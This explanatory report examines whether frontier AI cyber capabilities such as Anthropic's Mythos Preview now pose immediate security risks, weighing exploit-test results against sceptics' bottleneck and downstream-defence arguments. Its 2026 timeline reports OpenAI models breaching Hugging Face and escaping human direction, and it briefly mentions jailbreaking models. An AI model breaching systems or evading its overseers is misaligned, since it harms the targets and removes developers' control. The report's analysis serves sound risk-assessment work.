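# Whether AI models' cyber capabilities now pose direct security risks, and what that changes in the case for frontier AI risk

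## Cyber capability thresholds and the earlier argument about AI risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which currently come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models can write and analyse code, and their ability to find bugs is useful both for fixing software and for breaking into it. For several years, governments and developers treated break-ins mainly as a danger of future models. By the start of 2025, researchers had built AI systems that found and exploited flaws in real software on their own. In 2026, Google attributed some real-world attacks to AI agents, which are models set up to carry out many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. Whether the danger is now immediate depends on how much of an attack these systems can carry out, who has them, and how fast everyone else can repair their software.

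### The course of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone make it do what its owner does not allow. Suppose a hospital's web server fails to check one kind of incoming request. An attacker who knows about this flaw can do little with it without an exploit, which is a working method or program that uses the flaw. If the software's maintainers do not know about the flaw, it is a zero-day, and the hospital has no fix, or patch, to install. Once they release a patch, the flaw becomes an N-day, which is publicly known but still open on every machine without the patch.

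The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given machine. It can last weeks, because administrators test changes first to avoid disrupting systems that people depend on. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by an expert panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in common encryption software that kept exposing systems for weeks after a patch was available.

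An attacker needs more than a flaw to break in. The attacker usually begins with reconnaissance, working out which programs the hospital runs and who works there. They may then get in through the exploit or through phishing, which uses a deceptive message to trick an employee into giving up a password. The first machine rarely holds anything valuable and the first account rarely has many rights, so the attacker tries to gain more rights and moves from machine to machine. Malware, or harmful software, may keep a channel open for further commands. The attacker does the harm at the end, by copying out patient records or releasing ransomware, which locks the hospital's files until someone pays.

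Security researchers have standard ways to describe this sequence. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) divides it into seven steps, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. Anthropic investigators Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted real AI-enabled attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' tactics and techniques.

The length of the sequence matters a good deal for AI. A model reading source code has the whole problem in front of it, while one inside an unfamiliar network has to explore, guess and recover from its own errors. The *International AI Safety Report* panel observed that one wrong character can make an attempt fail. Testers therefore use different tests for different abilities. A capture-the-flag challenge is a puzzle that requires breaking into a system to reach protected data, and it often tests a single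 skill. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must carry out a many-step attack. Some researchers also estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate. According to the panel's 2025 figures, models without guidance solved none of the challenges in one capture-the-flag set that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes.

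### If a model can do X

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which the organization setting it believes a model needs stronger safeguards or limits on its use. Developers set these thresholds in published policies called frontier AI frameworks, where they also commit to a response when a model reaches one. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

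Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments, explained them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. His worked example concerned chemical and biological weapons. If a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing such a weapon, its developer could offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer would also have to guard the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, because anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse. A developer that could do neither should not even store the model.

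Karnofsky thought that conditional commitments would appeal to people who disagreed about timing. Someone who expected dangerous models within a year and someone who never expected them could accept the same commitment, since the sceptic would expect it to require little beyond testing. The compromise holds only while models are clearly below the threshold. When a model comes near it, the same two people have to decide whether the model has crossed it, and their disagreement returns and can now affect when the model is released.

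Testing does not cleanly settle whether a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold. Evaluators cannot run the feared event as an experiment, so they set easier tasks. If a model fails them, evaluators infer that it is still some way from the threshold, but passing is much weaker evidence that it has reached it. Karnofsky therefore recommended a buffer, with safeguards starting when a dangerous ability is near but not yet clearly present. Anthropic did something similar in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that the company applied stricter protections against help with weapons because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, although its tests had found no definitive evidence that it had. A developer's decision to activate safeguards may therefore reflect uncertainty rather than a confirmed capability.

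A threshold can be based on training compute, estimated risk, specific outcomes or capability. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Risk is what everyone cares about, but nobody can estimate it reliably. An outcome threshold could be the compromise of a well-defended corporate network. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most cyber thresholds are based on capability, as a workable compromise, and that they cluster around two conditions: a model enables people with limited expertise to conduct sophisticated attacks, or an AI system carries out an entire attack without human intervention. Companies word these conditions differently, and the Forum concedes that nobody has defined how much help counts as "significant".

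### Capability, uplift, use and harm

Much confusion about AI and cyberattacks comes from mixing up evidence of capability, uplift, use and harm. Capability is what a model can do, usually as measured in a test. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it. Use is what attackers actually do with models, and harm is what their victims lose.

In the final of a competition organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities planted in real software. This striking result does not show how much the system would help a criminal group that already has good tools, or a novice who would not know what to do with the results. Attackers can also use models without gaining much from them. State-sponsored groups have asked models to translate technical papers and fix scripts, tasks they could already do. Cyber capabilities can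 also reduce harm. Google's Big Sleep agent helped find an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, which led to a repair.

The last step, from use to harm, is the hardest to measure. Ransomware attacks and credential theft rose between 2024 and 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could not determine how much of any increase in attacks came from AI and how much from better detection or other causes. It judged that AI's contribution to data and credential theft was limited and probably secondary, but that some attackers would have been unlikely to launch their attacks without it. Aggregate figures can therefore barely change even when AI gives a few people large uplift.

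Guo and colleagues tried to distinguish the levels by grading the evidence for each step of an attack, from no demonstrated effect, through research papers and early real cases, to large-scale deployment. They found that most AI-driven attacks on software were still at the research stage, while attacks on people, such as phishing and deepfakes, were already happening on a large scale.

### The earlier risk case

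A risk case is the argument, with its premises and evidence, that frontier AI could cause severe harm. Writers before 2026 seldom set out the cyber version in full, but it reconstructs fairly naturally as a chain:

1. Future models may become able to carry out serious cyberattacks, or to make them much easier.
2. Attackers will get hold of these models.
3. Defences will not keep up.
4. The harm will be severe.

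The claim about future models was a forecast, and the "may" in the premise expressed real uncertainty. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* predicted that the spread of generative AI would "almost certainly" let less sophisticated attackers do things previously beyond them, but that it was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that even the most powerful models of the time could not yet pose catastrophic risks.

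Attackers can obtain a capable model by jailbreaking a commercial one, which means getting it to comply with requests it would normally refuse, or by stealing its weights. They can also wait for an open-weight model of similar ability, which anyone can download and run offline, where no company can watch for misuse or close their accounts.

The premise about defences is the most contestable of the four, because defenders can use the same models and can often inspect their own code before anyone else does. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, AI would favour attackers only if it automated tasks needed for attack without automating the matching defences, or if attackers had cutting-edge models that some defenders lacked. The report considered the second condition plausible for hospitals, small firms and electricity substations, which have tight budgets or strict rules about new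 technology. It also expected a transition period in which attackers find flaws in old code, written before AI tools could inspect it, faster than defenders can fix them. Guo and colleagues likewise argued that attackers would probably gain more in the short term and that a coordinated effort could later shift the advantage to defenders. On this reading, the premise concerns a dangerous period, and the case for alarm depends on how long that period lasts and what happens during it.

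The earlier argument relied on precedent to show how severe cyberattacks could be. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to study events such as the Morris worm of 1988 and NotPetya, malware that spread across the world in 2017, when imagining the worst outcomes. Stuxnet, which disrupted Iran's nuclear facilities, showed that code can damage machinery. These cases establish that cyberattacks can be severe, but none involved frontier AI, so they do not show whether AI would make severe attacks more common. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio et al., 2024) defined risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. By that definition, many small thefts and one attack on a power grid could both count as large risks, although they call for different safeguards.

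The conclusion needs all four premises. Strong evidence that models can carry out cyberattacks raises the probability of severe harm, but any weak premise later in the argument still limits that probability. The argument also assumes that a human attacker obtains a model and directs it, so it does not cover a model that breaks into a real system during its developer's own tests.

### From scenarios to incidents

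Successive editions of the *International AI Safety Report* show how the evidence behind this argument changed. The "Cyber offence" section of the January 2025 edition described "growing but currently limited risks". Attackers were beginning to use general-purpose AI, and state-sponsored groups were exploring how it could help with reconnaissance. AI systems had found and exploited vulnerabilities in real open-source projects without human help, but published systems had not yet carried out a real intrusion autonomously. The section focused mainly on benchmarks and on what might happen if attackers adopted AI faster than hospitals did.

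By February 2026 the panel saw "strong evidence" that criminal and state-sponsored groups were actively using AI in their operations. A table in its 2026 edition lists observed trends in several kinds of attack alongside AI's probable contribution. Underground markets were selling ready-made AI tools to people with little skill. One developer had reported in November 2025 that an attacker used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people intervening only for critical decisions.

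The change was smaller than the new title might suggest. The panel still knew of no attack that was autonomous from start to finish, which it attributed to models issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of what they had done and failing to recover from simple errors. It also thought AI had mainly made existing methods faster or more widespread. The main change between the two editions was in the evidence about attackers' use of AI, with very little change in the evidence about harm.

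### The events of 2026

- **April.** Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, an effort with large technology companies to secure critical software, which it had formed because of the abilities of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company restricted access to the model instead of releasing it generally.
- **May.** In its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's team for tracking attackers, reported the first zero-day exploit in criminal hands that it believed someone had developed with AI.
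- **July.** OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, an incident that Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, described as the first in which the developer's models escaped human direction.
- **November.** Google reported what Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, called a first of its kind. Before that, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, Google had seen no fully autonomous attack from start to finish.

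*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) noted that the November attack exploited flaws that already had patches, so it is an example of N-day exploitation and the patch gap. The threshold in the subtitle of Google's November report, "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", refers to what attackers do, not to a threshold that a developer set in a framework. Mancini reported that the stage Google says attackers have reached still involves at least one human operator, so it is somewhat unclear how much of the operation ran unattended.

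People have drawn three conclusions from this year's developments. The first is that models have crossed a threshold that makes the danger immediate. The policy institute IAPS takes this view in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, which urges policymakers to treat Mythos Preview and the trend behind it as a national security risk. The second is that showing models are capable of attacks does not yet show that they are causing harm. The sceptics whose case appears in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) add that Anthropic may have exaggerated the capabilities themselves. The third is that defenders gain most from wide access to these models, so restrictions meant to slow attackers may slow the people who repair software even more.

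## The view that a threshold has been crossed

The case that AI has crossed a threshold relies on *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) more than on any other document. Published in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the model, it described a month of tests and called Mythos Preview "a watershed moment for security". It reported that the model can find zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and write exploits for them, when a user asks it to. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed more generally that AI models can now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at this work.

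The argument built on these findings goes roughly like this:

1. Mythos Preview can find and exploit serious flaws in well-tested software with almost no human direction.
2. Its skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, without special training in attacks.
3. Other developers are making the same improvements, so their models will acquire the skill too, and some of those developers may take fewer precautions.
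4. People with no security training can get working exploits from such a model.
5. Access to a model therefore replaces expertise that used to be scarce, and far more people can carry out serious attacks.

If this is right, one company's decision to restrict one model only buys time.

### How Anthropic tested the model

The researchers placed a program and its source code in a container, an isolated computing environment with no internet connection. They gave Mythos Preview coding tools and a one-paragraph request that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where there might be flaws, ran the program to check, and repeated these steps as needed. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, which it demonstrated.

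Many copies of a model working on the same program tend to find the same flaw, so the researchers assigned each copy to a different file. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting, and the copies started with the top-rated files. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. Another copy then read each bug report and judged whether the flaw was real and important, which removed valid reports of flaws that would affect almost nobody. The researchers did not tell the model where to look or how to attack, so the results mostly reflect the model's own ability.

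Carlini and colleagues concentrated on unknown flaws because a model may remember known ones from its training. When they gave Mythos Preview old flaws in Linux, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. The researchers also looked mainly for errors in how programs handle memory, partly because checking tools can confirm these almost perfectly. Logic errors, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, have no such automatic check, so the model's reports of them need more human review.

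### What Mythos Preview did in the tests

The clearest comparison with an earlier model uses flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time, had found these flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, and Firefox's developers had fixed them all in the next version. When the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to turn the flaws into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more cases. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

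Both models started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found, so the experiment tested their ability to write exploits, not to find flaws. The target was a test program that imitated one part of Firefox without the browser's sandbox, which confines any harmful code a web page manages to run. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6 under the same conditions, but the result does not mean it had 181 ways to take over an up-to-date browser. Carlini and colleagues say the model also exploited current browsers, in one case producing a web page that could take control of a visitor's operating system. Staff worked with the model to extend that exploit, so the model did not develop it entirely on its own.

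A broader internal benchmark also tested discovery. It covers about a thousand open-source projects with roughly 7,000 entry points, which are places where testers can feed data into the code. Each model gets one run at each entry point, and the researchers grade the worst crash it causes from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6, each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at grade 1, about 100 at grade 2, and one at grade 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at grades 1 and 2 and a handful at grades 3 and 4, and it reached grade 5 on ten fully patched targets.

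Ten out of 7,000 is a success rate of about one in 700. That low rate offers limited protection, because an attacker needs only one way in and can pay for more attempts. The two older models had no full takeovers under the same rules.

By April, Anthropic had thousands of reports of flaws that the model rated as high or critical in severity. The company hired security contractors to check reports before passing them to the software's maintainers. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed, and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, if the pattern held for the rest, the reports would include more than a thousand critical flaws. That extrapolation is weaker than the percentages because Anthropic sends contractors the flaws it considers most severe, so the 198 reports may not resemble the others.

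Mythos Preview had some important failures in the tests. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, it found flaws that someone could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layered defences prevented it from exploiting any of them. It did better at local attacks, in which someone with an ordinary account takes full control of the machine. It produced nearly a dozen exploits of this kind, each combining two to four flaws. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers apart when they share a computer, but could not write a working exploit for it.

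Mythos Preview had more success against FreeBSD, another operating system used on servers. It found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service and wrote an exploit that let anyone on the internet take complete control of an affected server. This took several hours, with no human help after the initial request. An outside security company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it. This is probably the best published evidence that a threshold has been crossed, since outsiders can examine the flaw and compare how much help each model needed.

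### The price of a 27-year-old flaw

Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security that runs on many firewalls and routers. The flaw comes from two small mistakes in code added in 1998 to track which pieces of a transmission have arrived. Together, they let someone crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. An attacker can't use the flaw to read files or take control, but repeated crashes could bring down a company's network. Human reviewers of OpenBSD had missed the flaw for 27 years, and its developers have since fixed it.

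The model found the flaw in one of about a thousand runs, which together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Anyone who wanted this flaw would have had to pay for the whole search, though $20,000 is not a large sum for a criminal group, let alone a government.

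A similar search of FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. It found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that, according to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. The researchers thought the flaw would be hard to exploit, so it is better evidence of an ability to find flaws than of an ability to exploit them.

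N-days cost even less to exploit, because the model does not have to search for them. The researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked out 40 as exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write an exploit giving full control succeeded. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Skilled researchers have historically needed days or weeks per exploit. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so the time this took protected organizations that were slow to install fixes. If models remove most of that delay, the patch gap becomes more dangerous even if its length stays the same.

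### From coding skill to attack skill

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software. Carlini and colleagues attribute its ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. This is plausible because attacking software relies on programming skills. To find a flaw, a programmer has to notice a difference between what code is supposed to do and what it does, and repairing the flaw requires the same understanding. Writing an exploit is also a kind of programming, which mostly involves combining established techniques and correcting mistakes until the result works.

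Mythos Preview likewise relied on known techniques, even where the flaws and the combinations of techniques were new. The researchers find this little reassurance, because most human attackers also rely on known techniques. They add that some defences work mainly by making an attack tedious. This deters a person who has to spend weeks on an exploit, but a model can repeat dull steps cheaply and in many copies at once. Defences that impose a hard barrier should remain more effective.

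If attack skill follows from coding skill, developers cannot easily avoid producing it. Companies that sell coding assistants want their models to understand large programs and fix bugs without supervision, and a model that improves at those tasks will probably improve at exploiting vulnerabilities too. Commercial competition would then spread the skill even if no developer intended it.

The evidence for this step is suggestive. Anthropic says the jump from two Firefox exploits to 181 came without dedicated training, but outsiders cannot check this directly because only the company knows in detail what its training included. A better test is whether other developers' models have reached similar levels, and the evidence since April supports the argument. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography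 that protects the internet. Two companies with different models got comparable results within months of each other, as one would expect if the ability comes from general progress. This does not show how soon open-weight models, or developers with fewer precautions, will catch up.

### Whether access replaces expertise

The step about expertise most affects how many people could carry out attacks. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find flaws that would let them run their own code on someone else's machine, and had complete, working exploits by morning. Professional testers told the company that some of the exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.

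In a similar example from cryptography, Anthropic reported in July that Mythos Preview had helped find an attack on HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant digital signature method. Because of the attack, HAWK's users would have to double the size of their keys to keep the same level of security. According to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, the person running the experiment had no particularly relevant expertise and contributed only project management. HAWK was still a candidate in a US standards contest, so the attack did not break an established standard.

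These cases come close to the common cyber threshold of enabling people with limited expertise to conduct sophisticated attacks. But engineers at an AI company are not typical novices. They can program, know how to direct a model, have plenty of computing power and can use a version that does not refuse the request. The overnight exploits show that a good programmer no longer needs a security specialist to write an exploit. It is less clear whether someone who cannot program would do as well, and the exploit is only one part of an attack.

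The other common threshold is a fully automated attack. The FreeBSD case meets it only for discovery and exploitation, because Mythos Preview worked on an isolated copy of the software. It did not have to choose a victim, move through an unfamiliar network or avoid detection.

### Unpublished findings and published hashes

Outsiders could not inspect much of the evidence when Anthropic made its claims, because fewer than 1% of the flaws had been fully fixed by April and details of the rest would have helped attackers. They could study the flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD and two exploits for older Linux flaws, but not the exploits for current browsers or the thousands of other reports. They therefore largely had to trust Anthropic on the claim about every major browser and operating system, which is the best evidence of how general the skill is. The account of the overnight exploits also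 omitted how many engineers tried and how often they failed.

Carlini and colleagues published 15 cryptographic hashes so that others could check some of this later. A hash function converts a document into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter changes the string, and in practice nobody can work backwards from the string to the document or find another document that produces the same string. Anthropic can therefore publish the hash of an exploit while keeping the exploit secret. When it later releases the exploit, anyone can hash it and check whether the strings match. The company promised to release each one once the affected software had a fix, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw.

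A matching hash proves that Anthropic had the document in April but nothing about its contents, and the researchers note that the files could be empty. Security experts cannot judge whether an exploit works until they see it. The hashes also cover only a small selection that the company chose, so they can confirm particular claims about browsers, phones or cryptographic software, but not the total of several thousand flaws or the model's overall success rate.

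### The Five Eyes warning

In June the view gained support from the government cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the heads of the agencies warned business leaders that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They added that AI already lowers barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

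The statement names no company or model and gives no figures. A separate release from New Zealand's NCSC, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), is more specific, linking the warning to frontier AI's ability to find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed and scale. In *Intel agencies*, CyberScoop took the agencies to mean that the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak would become broadly available within months.

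The agreement of signatories such as the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre carries some weight, because they may have access to classified evidence and have no product to sell. But the statement is hard to use as independent confirmation. It gives no evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how far the agencies relied on their own tests rather than on developers' reports. Much of it is also a forecast. The agencies say the measures they recommend, including faster patching, replacing unsupported systems and limiting who can reach critical ones, are "not new, but are now urgent".

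### Results against RSA

Results from the autumn extended the argument from software flaws to encryption. RSA, a common method for protecting messages and verifying digital signatures, uses a public key that contains the product of two large primes. Anyone who factors this number, meaning they recover the two primes, can work out the private key and then read protected messages or forge signatures. Numbers with more bits are much harder to factor, and researchers track progress with a published set of challenge numbers.

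On 3 September, Eric Lu announced that an 862-bit challenge number had been factored (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). On 19 September, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) recorded that an 896-bit number had been factored with the help of Claude. The record before these two results had stood since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) stressed that non-quantum computers still cannot factor the 2048-bit numbers used in modern RSA keys.

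Claude's contribution was mostly engineering. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used it to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the chips that AI data centres use in large numbers. The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. An attacker would still need that hardware, but the model made the specialist programming easier, much as it did for software exploits.

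Google DeepMind went further in November by improving the attacks themselves. Its AI agents, working with human cryptographers, made it cheaper to forge signatures and factor keys with 1024-bit RSA, an older and weaker version. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that keys of 2048 bits and above remain secure, so the direct danger is to organizations that still rely on old keys. Because experts took part throughout, the results are weaker evidence that novices could do the same.

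Anthropic and OpenAI's December announcement concerns cryptography that people use now. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency and two other federal bodies had said that AI companies' discoveries affected some current encryption but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts also saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. These statements are compatible, since a mathematical weakness can make an attack easier without making it practical. The companies have withheld their methods, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. However, Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, which is some evidence that they think the problem is real.

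## The view that capability is not yet harm

Many sceptics accept that AI models have become better at finding and exploiting flaws. Isaac Evans, founder of the software security company Semgrep, called Mythos Preview "a real technical advance" in *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a Reuters analysis from May published in Insurance Journal. But he thought the public response went beyond what anyone knew about how attackers could use these abilities in practice.

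Critics tend to combine three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that an attack requires so much besides an exploit that making exploits easier to produce may add little harm. The second is that defenses should be built mainly into the systems under attack, whatever models the attackers have. The third is that AI companies exaggerate their models' abilities. Exaggeration is a separate question from danger, because a company could exaggerate an ability that is still dangerous or accurately report one that changes very little.

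### What an attack needs besides an exploit

A ransomware gang needs a victim that can pay, a way into its network, a way to move around undetected, and a way to collect and launder the money. Its members also have to be willing to risk prison. A model that writes exploits helps the gang get in, but if something else limits the number of attacks, that help may hardly matter.

Criminals already had many ways to break into systems. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, told Reuters that ransomware attacks were happening in under an hour and that most threats still did not rely on AI. *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, a blog post from the security company TrustedSec, describes a period when anyone could rent a kit of ready-made browser exploits very cheaply. Attackers still make money from weaknesses that defenders have left open for months, and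 an attacker who can use one of these has little need for a zero-day.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this intuition into a method in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They argued that frontier AI is dangerous in this field mainly because it could drastically reduce the resources needed for stages of an attack that used to require a lot of them. They define a bottleneck as any stage that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. A high score on a hacking test is therefore most worrying when the skill it measures would remove a bottleneck.

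An example with invented costs shows why:

| Stage | Ransomware attack on a mid-sized company | Spying on a well-defended company |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and studying the target | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Finding a flaw and writing an exploit | $10,000 | $400,000 |
| Moving through the network undetected | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Collecting the ransom or using the data | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| **Total** | **$100,000** | **$600,000** |

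If AI makes the second stage 100 times cheaper, the ransomware attack costs $90,100, a saving of about 10%, and the spying operation costs $204,000, a saving of about two-thirds. In general, if a stage makes up a share s of the total cost and becomes k times cheaper, the attacker saves s × (1 − 1/k) of the total. The saving can never exceed that stage's share of the total, however good the model gets at it.

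A 10% saving could still increase the number of attacks by much more than 10%. The gang can now profit from companies that would yield between $90,100 and $100,000, which it previously had no reason to attack, and there may be many of them. So harm need not grow in proportion to the fall in the price of exploits, but the argument does not show that it will grow by less.

Rodriguez and colleagues also asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the resources needed to repeat thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The estimates assumed a Google security specialist of median skill working without AI. On average, the experts estimated that 36% of the resources would go to weaponization, which means preparing the malicious code and other tools. Reconnaissance would take 19%, and exploitation, the use of those tools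 to break in, about 10%.

By these estimates, if weaponization cost nothing, the cost of a typical attack of this kind would fall by a factor of only about 1.6, a much smaller change than a drop from weeks to hours for one exploit. But weaponization is also the largest bottleneck, and preparing exploits is what Mythos Preview does best. Reconnaissance is the next largest, and much of it is reading and sorting information, which also suits a language model. The estimates are rough, since only one or two experts costed each case. The cases were also all exceptionally severe, so everyday crime may have different bottlenecks.

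The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI is making the other stages easier too. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) described growing automation of the steps that keep malware running, hide it and send it commands. On this account, an AI agent is useful to attackers if it excels in speed, scale, scope or sophistication, even if skilled people remain better at each task. For example, an agent that does mediocre work on a thousand networks at once could cause more harm than an expert working on one.

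The automated attack that Google reported in November weakens the claim that people must carry out the later stages of an attack by hand. It provides much less evidence about how hard it is to launder money or how many people want to commit serious crimes. Those limits may matter most for the fear that AI will turn large numbers of novices into attackers, because a novice with a working exploit still needs a motive and a way to profit.

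### Whether the harm has risen

If AI cyber capabilities were quickly leading to harm, figures on cyber incidents should start to show it. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents, Edelman reported in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*. *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 3 December, reported that ransomware and other destructive attacks had fallen in recent months by some measures.

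This is probably the sceptics' best evidence because it concerns harm directly, but it has two important gaps. A poll of individuals can miss a break-in at a company they have never heard of, and a count of incidents gives a small theft the same weight as a huge one. The Council on Foreign Relations article also mentions that North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance in October. It does not attribute the theft to AI, but a single loss of that size would barely affect a count of incidents.

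Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, suggested other reasons why we might not see disasters: safeguards may be working, most breaches may still be hidden, or attackers may be slow to change their habits. These were good explanations in the spring, when few people had access to the strongest models, but they become less convincing the longer the figures stay flat while access widens.

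### Defences outside the model

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the main defences against misuse have to be "downstream" of the model, in the systems that attackers target. They say this is because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. They also expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

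Their example is a phishing attack on an employee of a large company. The attacker scans social media profiles, picks out people who have revealed personal details, and has a model write each of them a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. The harm comes from combining them, and only the attacker's software contains the whole plan. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell phishing from marketing, so it has to either refuse many honest customers or help some criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and restricted account permissions work against the attack regardless of who wrote the message.

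A request for a browser exploit looks much more suspicious than a request for an email, so the example does not apply perfectly. But a security team testing its own browser would also ask for an exploit. The developer can reduce the problem by checking who its customers are.

Kapoor and Narayanan applied the argument to Mythos Preview in May, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They pointed out that tools "superhuman" at finding flaws have existed for years. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program many unusual inputs to see what makes it crash. Anyone can download them, and they have become standard defensive tools. When worms began to spread across the early internet, the lasting response was to make the targets more secure, through safer browsers, better patching and rewards for people who reported flaws.

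The comparison with fuzzers is stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them. A fuzzer produces a crash, but a person usually has to work out whether the crash matters and how to exploit it. That work slowed attackers, and Mythos Preview can now do much of it.

There is some direct evidence that downstream defences hold up against the new models. Mythos Preview failed to exploit Linux remotely, which Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic's Mythos Is Here* attributes to years of work on the kernel's protections. A co-author of an expert consultation on AI and cybersecurity said in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem* (2026) that limiting a model's release is not enough and that resilience across many layers of defence matters more. Security experts interviewed for Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) also thought that established controls could manage most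 of the threat.

Somebody has to install these defences, though, and a well-protected Linux server does nothing for a school that runs old software and has no security staff. Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this objection. They agree that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and that attackers can skip the slow process by which organizations adopt new technology. The point about attackers matters because slow adoption is central to their forecast that AI's economic effects will be gradual. Their case for downstream defence is therefore partly a recommendation, and they describe the US government's record of acting on such recommendations as underwhelming.

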